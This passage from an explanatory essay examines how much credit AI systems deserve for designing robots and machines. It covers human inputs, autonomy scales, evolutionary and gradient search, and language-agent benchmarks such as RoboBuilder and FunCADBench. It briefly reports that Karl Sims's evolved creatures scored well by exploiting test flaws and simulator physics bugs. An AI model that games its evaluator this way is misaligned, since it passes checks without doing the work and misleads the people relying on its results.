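- The parts library is the stock of motors, wheels and joints that the system can use, with their dimensions and strengths.
- The evaluator is the simulator, test or scoring rule that separates good designs from bad ones.
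- Examples are earlier designs that the system learns from or receives with its instructions.
- Choice among outputs means that a person looks at several designs and keeps one.
- Repair of errors includes small corrections, such as moving a screw to where a screwdriver can reach it.
- Physical work covers printing, wiring, assembly, and carrying the robot back to the start line after each test.

One sentence can supply several of these. For example, "Design a six-wheeled robot that climbs kerbs" gives a goal and narrows the search space.

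The evaluator is easy to overlook because it looks like equipment. A program that draws chassis at random, with no knowledge of mechanics, could eventually find a good one if an accurate simulator scored its drawings. Nearly all the engineering knowledge in that chassis would have come from the people who wrote the simulator. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which sorts AI systems for scientific research into levels, therefore separates authority over validation from carrying out the work. At its level 2, the AI does substantial parts of a study, but people keep the authority to verify and accept the result.

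### The removal test

To find out how much an input mattered, one can remove it and see whether the result still appears. This test broadens the idea of an intervention to include help that people give before and after the task.

A tester would run the project many times with the input and many times without it. If $R$ is the share of runs that produce a working design, the contribution of input $i$ is:

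$$C_i = R(\text{all inputs}) - R(\text{all inputs except } i)$$

Taking an input away can be a misleading test of who designed a machine. Cutting the electricity would stop the design work, but that doesn't make the power company a designer. It is better to replace the person with a substitute that has no design knowledge, such as a random draw in place of someone who picks the winning design. The tester should also remove inputs in groups. If two reviewers would each have caught the same wiring fault, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the fault through.

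A person who only presses start contributes nothing to the design, since a timer could press the button with the same result. In real projects, though, that person has often typed the request as well, which is a separate input.

Now suppose that a person receives 100 designs, discards 99 and shows the hundredth to the press. Each design has an independent 2% chance of working, and the person can recognise one that works. The chance that the batch contains at least one is:

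$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The AI appears to succeed 87% of the time. If its designs were picked at random instead of by a person, it would succeed 2% of the time. The person's choices therefore contribute 85 percentage points, even though the person did none of the drawing.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI agent called Aletheia worked through 700 open problems. AI checks narrowed the results, and human experts then judged which were correct and new. The lectures also credit Aletheia with producing the entire mathematical content of a paper without human intervention, although the research team had set the calculation. Experts can judge a proof by reading it, but to be sure about 100 robot designs, a team would have to build all 100.

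A harder case is the programmer who wrote the simulator years earlier and has never heard of the delivery robot. Without the simulator, the agent could not tell a stable robot from one that tips over, so its success rate would fall. Luck and d'Inverno report a related argument from the AI researcher Luc Steels, who refused to call most robots autonomous because they are not independent of their designers' control. But the programmer described gravity and friction, and never decided how many wheels the robot should have.

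One test is whether the simulator would be equally useful for designing a crane. If it would, it is a general tool, and its author should be treated like the author of a physics textbook. If somebody adjusted the scoring so that low, six-wheeled bodies would win, that person made a design decision in advance, and the period t should start early enough to include it.

A human engineer would also fail the test. She relies on a client for her brief, on suppliers for motors, and on published standards for how to make a battery safe. If relying on other people rules out autonomy, then no designer has ever been autonomous, and saying that an AI isn't autonomous doesn't distinguish it from a human designer.

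Philosophers face the same difficulty with people in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account of basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent person, must count most adults as autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno hold that an agent does not lose its autonomy just by depending on another for a particular goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it by providing resources. For example, a supplier's catalogue limits the engineer to certain motors but saves her from making her own.

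The fair comparison is therefore with the team that the AI replaces. If $h_{\text{team}}$ is what the team needed from people outside it and $h_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI needs from people, the inputs to count against the AI are those on its list but not on the team's:

$$h_{\text{extra}} = h_{\text{AI}} \setminus h_{\text{team}}$$

Both lists contain the client, the standards and the motors, so these don't affect the comparison. Suppose the AI also needs people to turn the catalogue into digital models, tune the simulator and choose from 100 designs. Those three jobs appear only on the AI's list, so the company has replaced its engineering team with a smaller one.

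The comparison has to include how much of each input the designers receive, as well as which inputs they receive. Human engineers may start with a one-page brief and call the client with questions, while the AI may need forty pages of requirements. The result also depends on the human team chosen for comparison, since an AI that matches two students may fall well short of an experienced firm. The comparison only addresses whether AI could replace human engineers. Judging whether AI could manage without people altogether requires counting the motors as a human input again.

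### Measuring the autonomy of AI agents

Feng and colleagues rate an agent by the role that it leaves to its user. Their example is an agent that helps to research the economic effects of generative AI:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a document on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them.
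3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user only provides things like passwords, helps when the agent is stuck, and signs off important actions.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise affect the work.

Other organisations have begun to use these levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

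Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a simple one process calculations all day unsupervised. A test of skill therefore doesn't measure autonomy, so Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until it passes. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to pass. This is close to the removal test, except that the tester adds help instead of taking it away.

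The top level of autonomy means different things on different scales. On the scale that Feng and colleagues use, a fully autonomous agent still works on a user's request. In *ZGCM-1*, the top level requires the AI to identify research objectives itself. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the highest level still has a person supply the idea, goals, metrics and constraints, and review the work from time to time. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a judgement from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That judgement is easier to defend if full autonomy requires agents to choose their own objectives than if it only requires them to work without further input, since any developer can build an agent that accepts no further input.

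Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the researchers timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

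New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

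The researchers also had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and nearly half were part of software engineering work.

These measures suit programming, where the computer that does the work can also record most of it. For the delivery robot, timing would start after people had written the simulator and digitised the parts, and stop before anyone cut metal. An uninterrupted forty-minute turn might produce a design that takes a technician three weeks to build and correct. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own data, since it may not be able to see customers review an agent's work later.

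A count of interventions also gives approving a bolt the same weight as choosing wheels over legs. Assisted evaluation would better measure what a buyer of design work needs to know, but Feng and colleagues warn that its repeated rounds can be costly even for software. With a physical machine, each round might require a new prototype.

A laboratory could instead record how many hours people spend on each of the eight inputs, from writing the simulator to repairing the prototype, and what share of the prototypes work. It would need the same records from a human team working to the same brief.

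## Search programs that design robot bodies

Both Northwestern robots in the headlines came from search programs, which test many bodies in simulation and keep the good ones. The programmers have to supply an encoding (a way of writing any allowed body as a list of numbers), a simulator, a way to score each body, and a rule for choosing the next body to try.

Suppose a program designs a small walking robot, and the encoding has just two numbers, leg length and body width. The list (10, 8) means legs 10 centimetres long and a body 8 centimetres wide. The score is the robot's speed in simulation. Robots with an extra leg or a wheel are outside the search space, because the two numbers can't describe them.

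The speed also depends on how the robot uses its legs, so the program has to search for a control program as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, write this as one search inside another:

$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega \in \Omega} R(\pi^*_\omega, \omega), \qquad \pi^*_\omega = \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, \omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is a body, $\Omega$ is the set of bodies that the encoding allows, $\pi$ is a control program and $R$ is the score. The inner search finds the best control program for one body, and the outer search compares the bodies. This nested search is slow because even a small change to a body can make its old control program useless.

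### Evolution

The oldest rule for choosing the next body imitates natural selection. The program starts with a population of bodies and scores them all. It then copies the best ones with small random changes, called mutations, and replaces weaker bodies with the copies. If the (10, 8) robot walks at 20 centimetres a second, its mutated copies might include an (11, 8) that walks at 22 and a (10, 9) that walks at 17. The program is then more likely to keep and copy the (11, 8), without needing a theory of why longer legs help.

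In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam, walked, jumped or followed a light. He encoded each creature as a diagram of linked nodes. Each node described a box-shaped part, its joint and a small control circuit. A node linked to itself produced a chain of repeated segments, like a tail. A typical population was 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer. Sims ran many separate evolutions and inspected the most successful creatures from each.

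Some of the creatures scored well because of flaws in the test or the simulation. A tall creature could score well for walking by falling over, so Sims let each one collapse before he started timing it. Evolution also favored creatures that gained free energy from bugs in the simulated physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a collection of these outtakes. The creatures existed only on the computer, so nobody had to test whether they would work in the physical world.

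Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, describe a program that started with 200 robots that had no parts. It could add, change or remove bars, artificial neurons, and actuators that lengthened or shortened a bar. It scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its control network. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulations, another program turned the winning stick figures into solid shapes by combining ready-made designs for a bar, a ball joint and an actuator. A 3D printer made each body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours, and people snapped in the motors.

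The researchers built three robots and compared them with their simulated versions:

| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality, corrected for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The robot with the lowest score in simulation travelled furthest in reality. Lipson and Pollack attribute the shortfall of the other two to limbs slipping on the surface, which means the simulated friction was unrealistic. All three moved as the simulator predicted, a considerable result in 2000. But the robots had no sensors and could only repeat a pattern of movements, so they were automated and not operationally autonomous.

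Lipson and Pollack claimed to have achieved "autonomy of design and construction". The science news site Hayadan reported a stronger claim from Pollack, that humans had neither designed nor manufactured the robots. The computing newsletter HPCwire (2000) reported that the computer was given information only about which parts it would use and the physics of their environment. According to the paper itself, humans fitted the motors, and their only other work was "informing the simulation about the 'universe' that could be manufactured". That includes the kinds of part, how they join, how the plastic bends and how a body grips the floor.

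### Gradients

Evolution wastes most of its simulations on bodies that turn out worse. A gradient-based program instead calculates how a small change to each number in the encoding would alter the score. For the (10, 8) robot, the calculation might show that speed would rise by 2 centimetres a second for each extra centimetre of leg and fall by 3 for each extra centimetre of width. The program would then lengthen the legs slightly and narrow the body a little more, perhaps to (10.4, 7.4), for a predicted gain of $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.6$ centimetres a second. The prediction is reliable only for small changes, so the program simulates the new body and calculates again.

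This requires a differentiable simulator, which means one built entirely from formulas whose rates of change a computer can work out. At each time step, the simulator calculates the robot's next state from its present state $s_t$, the motor command $a_t$ and the body $\omega$:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, \omega)$$

The program goes backwards through the simulation from the final score. At each step, it multiplies the effect of the state on the score by the effect of the body on the state, then adds up the results:

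$$\frac{dR}{d\omega} = \sum_t \frac{dR}{ds_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \omega}$$

This method suits soft robots because, as *Physics-Grounded Differentiable Simulation for Soft Growing Robots* (2025) explains, the gradients are more informative when a body is compliant. Whole-number features, such as the number of legs, are harder to handle because they can't change by fractions.

A gradient-based program designed the "instant evolution" robot of 2023, despite the robot's name. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of whole numbers by shaping the body with holes. They modelled it as a flat rectangle, 20 centimetres by 14, made of up to 2,816 elastic particles, with 64 round voids and 64 round patches of muscle placed at random. Particles became lighter and softer towards the centre of a void, and the program deleted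 those below a tenth of full mass. A void could therefore move, grow or shrink smoothly, and voids that merged at the edge of the body left gaps with legs between them.

The score was the average forward speed over about one simulated second. The starting body jiggled in place, but after nine revisions it moved at half a body length per second. Matthews and colleagues repeated the process from 99 other random starts, and the average across all 100 runs was 0.45 body lengths per second. The average fell to 0.31 when the program could change only the shape, and to 0.08 when it could change only the muscles. Ten bodies drawn at random hardly moved forward.

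The researchers built the final design from the first run at a quarter of its simulated size. They trimmed back muscles near the edge of the body, linked the muscles together, added stiffeners and put an air inlet in the top. Then they cast the robot in two silicone halves, glued them together and connected the inlet to an external valve that pumped air twice a second. Like the printed robots of 2000, the robot could not sense anything. The researchers dusted it and the floor with cornstarch to match the simulated friction, and placed it between two rails to keep it straight, although it could move without them. In repeated trials, it travelled significantly further than a silicone copy of the random starting body.

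### Larger building blocks

The programs in both of those projects built bodies from very simple elements. Two newer systems start with building blocks that are much more complete, which makes it easier to produce working robots.

*Text2Robot* (Ringel, Charlick and colleagues, Duke University, 2024) starts with a description of one to three words, such as "frog", and inserts it into a fixed sentence asking for a four-legged walking robot that resembles it. A commercial AI model called Meshy generates several 3D shapes, and a person discards any that are in separate pieces, lopsided or without four legs. Another program then cuts the shape into a body and legs. It puts the shoulders where the shape narrows on either side of the centre and the knees at the widest part of each leg, and makes room for eight motors.

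In each generation, the program keeps the best 100 robots and makes 100 new ones by changing or swapping limbs, bodies and joint directions. It trains a control program for every robot by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, guided by rewards. The user can give more weight to energy efficiency or accurate speed control. Robots that evolved on flat ground had large arched feet, while those that evolved on rough ground had small rounded ones, which were less likely to snag.

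Ringel and colleagues compared 150 of Text2Robot's starting robots with 150 from RoboGrammar, an older program that assembles robots from simple shapes. The Text2Robot designs learned to walk much better, which the researchers credit to knowledge of the physical world embedded in the AI model that generates the shapes. They built four of the evolved robots. Each took about a day to make, with only minutes of assembly by hand. The real robots replayed joint positions recorded in simulation, without correcting them. The researchers call Text2Robot an "A-to-Z" framework, but people had chosen the number of legs and motors before the user typed a prompt.

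The legged metamachines use the largest building blocks of all. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, a preprint on the robots in the 2026 headlines, designed a module that can already roll, turn and jump by itself. It consists of a ball and two rods, with 18 docking points where people can bolt on another module at any of three angles. Two modules fit together in 435 ways, and the researchers estimate the number of bodies with $N$ modules as:

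$$\frac{864^{\,N-1}}{N}$$

Five modules can be arranged in about 110 billion ways. To make the search manageable, the researchers generated 500,000 arrangements at random and trained a neural network to compress each one into eight numbers. They then used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the scores of untried bodies from those already tested and picks the one with the greatest expected improvement. For each candidate, the program tried 4,096 starting poses and trained a control program for a million time steps. It varied the simulated weight, friction and rod length during training so that the robot would not depend on exact values. Training took place on a flat virtual floor, but the real robots walked on sand, mud, gravel and grass.

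Yu and colleagues built three bodies that the search had found, with three, four and five modules. The bodies ranked in the same order of speed in reality as in simulation. The three-module body came from a search with extra rules, inspired by legged animals, that favoured tall bodies with paired legs. The researchers also built a hand-designed five-module robot with four legs and a flexible spine.

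Press reports confused these robots with one another. New Atlas' *AI-evolved adaptable robot is almost impossible to destroy* credits the design to AI but shows the "quadruped configuration", which people designed. Yu and colleagues used the same quadruped to test whether a metamachine could keep moving after losing legs. The article also mentions machines that can reconfigure themselves, but the metamachines cannot do this, and people have to bolt them together.

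### What people supplied

In all five projects, people set the task, defined the score and provided the simulator. The other contributions varied:

| Project | What the program could vary | What people fixed in advance | How people chose which bodies to show or build | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | Number, size and arrangement of parts; control circuits | Box-shaped parts; types of joint and sensor | Sims inspected the best of many runs | Nobody |
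| Lipson and Pollack | Bars, actuators and control network | Designs of the bar, joint and actuator; the plastic | From among the top scorers | A printer made the bodies and people added motors |
| Matthews and colleagues | Position and size of voids; position of muscles | Flat soft body; muscles that expand in unison | They took the result of the first run | People cast and glued the silicone |
| Ringel and colleagues | Shape of body and limbs; leg length; joint directions | Four legs, eight motors, electronics | They filtered the shapes, then built four high scorers | A printer made the parts and people assembled them |
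| Yu and colleagues | Number and arrangement of modules; pose; control program | The complete module; a maximum of five | They built three bodies from the search | People built the modules and bolted them together |

Northwestern Engineering announced the 2023 robot as a design "from scratch", and wrote that the researchers' input ended with the request for a machine that could walk. The phrase is fair in the sense that the program began with random voids and muscles and had no earlier robot to copy. But people had also decided that the robot would be soft and flat, that air would drive it, and that the program would shape it by moving holes. They also had to write the request as a formula for forward speed.

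The voids were essential. When Matthews and colleagues let the program adjust the particles directly, the body's shape did not change and the scores were much lower. This is close to testing the method without its encoding, which describes the body through voids. The comparison with randomly drawn bodies similarly tests the method without its gradient-based search, and removing that was just as damaging. Dividing the credit by percentages would be a mistake, because the voids and the gradients were useful only in combination.

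The researchers' later corrections mattered less. When Matthews and colleagues ran a further simulation with muscle trimming as a constraint on the search, the program produced the same body from the same starting point. Somebody still had to notice that the muscles needed trimming, but the trimming was not the reason the robot could walk.

### Is finding the shape the same as designing the robot?

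The argument behind the headlines runs roughly as follows:

1. No person found the robot's shape.
2. Finding the shape is designing the robot.
3. Therefore no person designed the robot.

No person found the shapes of the 2023 robot, the printed robots or the three metamachines that came from the search, but a person did find the quadruped's shape. The argument therefore depends on whether finding a shape amounts to designing a robot.

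A program could simulate all 435 two-module metamachines and output the fastest, a shape that no person had found. If a student bolted five of the same modules into a new kind of walker, her professor would credit her with the body plan and the laboratory with the modules. By the same standard, the program designed its robot's body plan, but engineers designed the motor housing, circuit board, battery compartment and joints, so it would be wrong to say that no person designed the robot.

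Human engineers also rely on parts that other people designed, so using ready-made modules does not rule out giving the program some credit. But an engineer who buys a motor usually also decides how to mount, power and cool it. Such decisions are a large part of detailed design, and the search programs did not make them. The 2023 robot's shape did not include an air inlet, and the printed robots of 2000 needed ready-made joints before anyone could print them.

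How much of the design a search covers depends on the encoding. Lipson and Pollack chose bars and neurons because simpler building blocks carry fewer human assumptions, and they describe a theoretical extreme in which a program would arrange individual atoms. Such a search would come close to designing the whole machine. There are about 110 billion possible five-module metamachines, but none has a wheel, so the number of possible bodies is a poor guide to how much of the design a search covers.

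Researchers don't start with atoms because, as Lipson and Pollack note, larger components lead to acceptable designs faster, although they exclude many possible designs. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) describes automatic robot design as still "in its infancy" after three decades, with few designs tried even in simulation. The metamachines, which could walk outdoors, used the most finished components.

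The researchers' best reply is that nobody foresaw the results. Sam Kriegman, who led the 2023 project, points out that his team never specified legs, yet the program produced a robot with three. Lipson and Pollack report that one of their robots was symmetrical although nothing in the code specified or rewarded symmetry. Pollack and colleagues later wrote about such results in *Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots* (2003). Kriegman told New Atlas that evolution can reveal designs "beyond what humans were previously capable of imagining".

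This reply refutes the suspicion that the programmers had built legs into the encoding. If Matthews and colleagues had drawn legs in advance, the 100 random starts would not have needed to discover them. The reply is less convincing about the holes in the 2023 robot, because people chose an encoding that shaped bodies by putting holes in them. The positions of the holes may still be unexplained, and Kriegman said his team did not really know what the holes do, though the robot walks worse or not at all without them.

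An experiment could test whether engineers would have designed the same forms by giving them the same modules, simulator and score. The hand-designed quadruped is a hint that they would not. The researchers were free to arrange the modules as they liked, and they designed a body with four legs and a spine, which moves like a lizard. The search produced a three-module body that lunges like a seal.

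Surprise alone is weak evidence of design, though. Sims did not foresee his cheating creatures either, and a random arrangement of modules would also be surprising. The search programs deserve credit because their surprising bodies also moved well, in several cases outside the simulator. They deserve it only for the features their encoding let them vary. The metamachine program could not have added a camera, even if one would have been useful, while an agent with no fixed encoding could at least propose it.

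## Language-model agents that design machines

A language-model agent writes each design as code, so it can propose anything the code can express, from a longer axle to a different kind of machine. It can also use what its model learned from text about gears, levers and motors from the start, while an evolutionary program has no engineering knowledge of its own.

### The design loop

In the loop described earlier, the agent writes a design and a control program, a checker and a simulator return results, and the agent revises. If the results show the delivery robot's front wheels stalled against a kerb with the motors at full power, the agent can change the gears to get more turning force. An evolutionary program would get only a low score for the same failure, and might then change any part of the robot.

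Nehme and colleagues put agents through this loop with real parts in their RoboBuilder test. The agents had a stock of 3,057 pieces of 132 types, mostly bricks, beams, pins, axles and gears that click together like a construction toy. The checker's rules were strict enough that people could build the designs that passed. For example, it rejected any design in which two parts overlapped by more than 0.3 millimetres. It also required the distance between two ordinary gears, in millimetres, to equal half their combined number of teeth, so a gear with 8 teeth and one with 24 had to be 16 millimetres apart.

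The agents had to get a robot across ten obstacles: a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, a set of bumps, a seesaw, and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each obstacle had three levels, making 30 tasks in all, and the higher levels had harder dimensions and shorter time limits. An agent had 30 simulations for each task. If it failed a task, it got 30 more and could add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part of its own design. The prompt included the instruction "Work autonomously; nobody will answer questions."

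Of the four models tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks in simulation, 24 of 30. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed 23, and Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5 passed 16. Most of the final designs rolled on wheels, but the agents also produced legged robots, trolleys that hung from the rope, large printed hoops, and a spoked wheel that vaulted the wall.

Two comparisons in the study resemble the removal test. When the researchers asked for a single design, with no checker or simulator to correct it, Opus 5.5 did best but passed only 2 of 30 tasks, so the loop accounts for 22 of the 24 tasks it passed with the loop. When they kept the simulator but replaced the language model with random search or an evolutionary program, no tasks were passed. Even with 300 simulations per task at the easiest level, those programs succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. The loop and the model's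 knowledge of engineering were therefore both necessary, although Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search program might have done better.

The agents explored few ideas. Only 4% of their revisions switched to a different kind of machine, and two-thirds adjusted the one they already had. Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57% of runs. Failed runs went a median of 33 simulations without improvement, yet the agents rarely abandoned the failing design. Sonnet 5.5 tried the most ideas and passed the fewest tasks. Nehme and colleagues suggest that the strongest agent did better because it started near a workable concept, as an experienced engineer would.

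### Tests and feedback

An agent can correct only the faults that its tests reveal. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with FunCADBench, a set of 46 mechanisms including clamps, locks, winches, clocks and a coin sorter. Each request states what the mechanism must do but not how. Unlike the agents in RoboBuilder, these agents drew every part themselves in CAD.

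Tests are hard to write before the mechanism has been designed. A test of an alarm clock, for example, has to begin by raising a weight or winding a spring, depending on which one drives the clock. The researchers therefore wrote a general template for each of the 46 tasks. For a winch, the template might require it to lift a load, hold it, release it and lock again. A second agent then adapted the template to each design by identifying the handle, the point where the load hangs and the quantities to measure. It could not change the design or drop a required function. An ordinary program decided from the measurements whether the mechanism had passed.

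The researchers varied what the designing agent received and counted how many of the 46 mechanisms passed a separate final test:

| What the agent received | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of every required function, with only "pass" or "fail" returned | 0 | 8 |
| Tests of every required function, with full results returned | 22 | 19 |
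| The same, but with no pictures | 20 | 18 |

When agents had only a simulator, they chose their own tests and often left something out. GPT-6 Astra ran the ticking mechanism of its alarm clock for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested the whole sequence of setting the alarm, letting it go off and stopping it while the clock kept time. In the finished design, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever.

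The "pass or fail" row shows how much the agents relied on explanations. A bare "fail" could mean that the handle turned the wrong way, that two parts had jammed, or that the test was faulty. The zero for GPT-6 Astra slightly overstates the effect, because the agent sometimes stopped early and submitted partial results. xAI's Grok 4.6 also fell sharply, from 19 to 8.

Removing the agents' access to images made little difference. They got most of their information about shape and movement from CAD measurements and simulation results, and seldom looked at images even when they had them. A human engineer would probably find it very hard to work without images.

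With full results, an agent could correct faults that appeared only on repeated use. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, designed a gripper that picked up a block and put it down correctly. The block then tipped over, so the jaws closed on nothing on the second attempt. The report gave the second grip's force as 0 newtons, below the required minimum of 10. The agent widened the pads and the block's support, and lowered the maximum force on the input from 50 newtons to 35. The second grip then reached 14.4 newtons.

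The researchers' templates count as part of the evaluator in the earlier count of human inputs. GPT-6 Astra completed 14 fewer mechanisms when it had a simulator but no templates. People may not always have to supply the templates, though. For requests outside the 46 tasks, Zhang and colleagues had the designing agent draft its own template and the second agent review it. They used this method to design a machine that lifts a chosen cup out of a group, and built a printed prototype. That is one example, and the success rates in the table do not measure how well agents write templates.

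The final test also has weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra set it up for every design, including its own, although a program decided whether each design passed. The simulator replaced some difficult physics with simpler formulas. In one gearbox, calculating the contact between gear teeth took nearly 90 minutes for six seconds of simulated movement, so agents could represent a pair of gears as a fixed relation between two turning shafts. A mechanism that passed might still jam when built. The researchers printed and filmed several prototypes as illustrations, but did not measure how many of the 46 would work.

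### From simulation to real courses

Nehme and colleagues measured this for their robots. They built the first 15 designs that passed in their original simulator, which relied on public data about the parts. None of the robots crossed its course in 44 total tries.

Opus 5.5 then helped correct the simulator. The agent requested simple measurements, and people made them by tilting the course boards or hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. The agent also compared films of the real robots with the simulated runs and added missing effects, such as studs that peel apart, chains that skip teeth and a battery whose voltage sags under load. The corrected simulator matched the outcome of 35 of the 38 filmed runs. Most of those runs had informed the corrections, so the simulator's performance on new robots is a better test.

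For that test, the researchers built every new design that passed a task in simulation. They counted a robot as successful if it crossed the real course in at least one of up to three tries. The chance that a task ends in a working robot on the first build is the chance of passing in simulation multiplied by the chance that a passing design works in reality. In the notation used earlier for the simulation-to-reality gap:

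$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr[V = 1] \times \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid V = 1\,]$$

The last column below applies this formula to the published results of the four agents together. The researchers do not report this calculation themselves.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Worked when built | First-build success across all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 40 (98%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 75% |
| 2 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 48% |
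| 3 | 19 of 40 (48%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 20% |

At level 3, agents found fewer designs that passed simulation, and a smaller share of those worked when built. The last column may be slightly too low, because nobody built the designs that failed in simulation and a few might have worked. It may also overstate how reliable the robots were, since a robot that failed twice and succeeded once counted as a success. At levels 1 and 2, 68% of individual tries succeeded.

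An agent that received videos of its robot failing at level 1 or 2 had to write down what happened and when, and whether the fault lay in the design, the simulator or the assembly. Its changes to its copy of the simulator were limited to two existing values, one new value and 150 lines of code. They counted only if the old robot then failed in simulation as it had in the video. The agent also had to show that its new design worked in at least three of five simulations with varied conditions, such as weaker motors.

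Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels to cross a set of bumps, but in the film of the physical robot, the wheels spun uselessly against a ridge. The agent lowered the coefficient of friction between plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30 in its simulator, which made the simulated wheels spin too. It then replaced them with "whegs" (wheels made of leg-like spokes) driven through worm gears, which turn slowly but with great force, and the new robot crossed the bumps.

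One round of this process cut failures from 18 to 5. Among designs that passed in simulation, the share that also worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%. Across all 80 tasks at those two levels, including those with no passing design, the share that worked in reality rose from 61% to 78%. Agents made their best choices when they replaced the mechanism on robots that had failed partway across, and all seven of those redesigns worked.

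Nehme and colleagues tested each redesign on the course where the original had failed, so the 93% measures recovery from a known failure. It does not necessarily show that the agent learned to design for courses of that kind. They also did not separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from the benefit of seeing the film.

Nehme and colleagues cite *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), in which Jingyi Chen and colleagues built three continuum robots designed by language models. A continuum robot bends along its whole length, like an elephant's trunk. These robots, like the bricks, behaved differently in reality than in simulation.

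### One machine for the whole job

The hardest RoboBuilder task was to design one robot for all ten obstacles at level 1, much as a delivery robot has to handle kerbs, slopes and gaps with the same body. The agent had 300 simulations and could write a separate control program for each obstacle. It had to design the whole frame for 3D printing and could take only components such as motors, gears and wheels from the stock.

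Each agent had passed nine or ten of these obstacles with separate robots, but its single robot crossed between three and six in simulation and between two and six in reality. A robot needed a high body for the bumps, a narrow body for the bridge, a long reach for the wall, and a light build that could hang from above for the rope. These requirements conflicted, and none of the four robots met them all.

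Dividing the work among several agents helped a little. In one version, ten specialist agents each worked on one obstacle and another agent combined their designs. Three of the four models then reached seven obstacles in simulation with their best version. An earlier version had lowered Opus 5.5's result from five obstacles to two. Nehme and colleagues ran each version only once and describe the experiment as exploratory.

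The researchers also had agents write measurable requirements before designing anything, as a human team would. A program then blocked any robot that didn't meet them from simulation. In one run, Opus 5.5 produced 88 designs that met all of its own requirements, but 67 failed in simulation, mostly by getting stuck. These 67 passed verification but failed validation, because the clearance, reach and motor force that the agent had asked for were not enough to cross the obstacles.

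FunCADBench shows the same decline as mechanisms become more complex. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per mechanism, with up to three hours of working time:

| Complexity | Mechanisms | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

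The models performed almost equally on simple mechanisms but very differently on medium ones. On complex ones, even the best model succeeded only a third of the time. All four failed on the coin sorter, the music box and the hinged toolbox. The researchers had given the toolbox the lowest grade for every kind of difficulty, so their grades are only a rough guide.

All four models did worst on mechanisms that depend on contact, in which parts have to catch, slide, lock or let go. Grok 4.6 designed a spring latch that opened properly, but when the door closed, the latch rested on the edge of the strike plate instead of dropping into the hole. The agent reshaped the sloping face and added a shoulder to catch the plate. That fixed the latching but left the latch overlapping the faceplate, so the agent cut away a little material there. A fraction of a millimetre can decide whether a latch works,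 and simulators are least reliable for friction and contact.

Grok 4.6 completed more mechanisms when it could make up to eight attempts at each and read the records of earlier attempts. It completed 36 of the 46, including six that no model had completed in a single attempt. Some of the failures in the table may therefore reflect the time limit more than a lack of ability. The extra attempts required more computing but no further human design work.

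### Screws, cables and circuit boards

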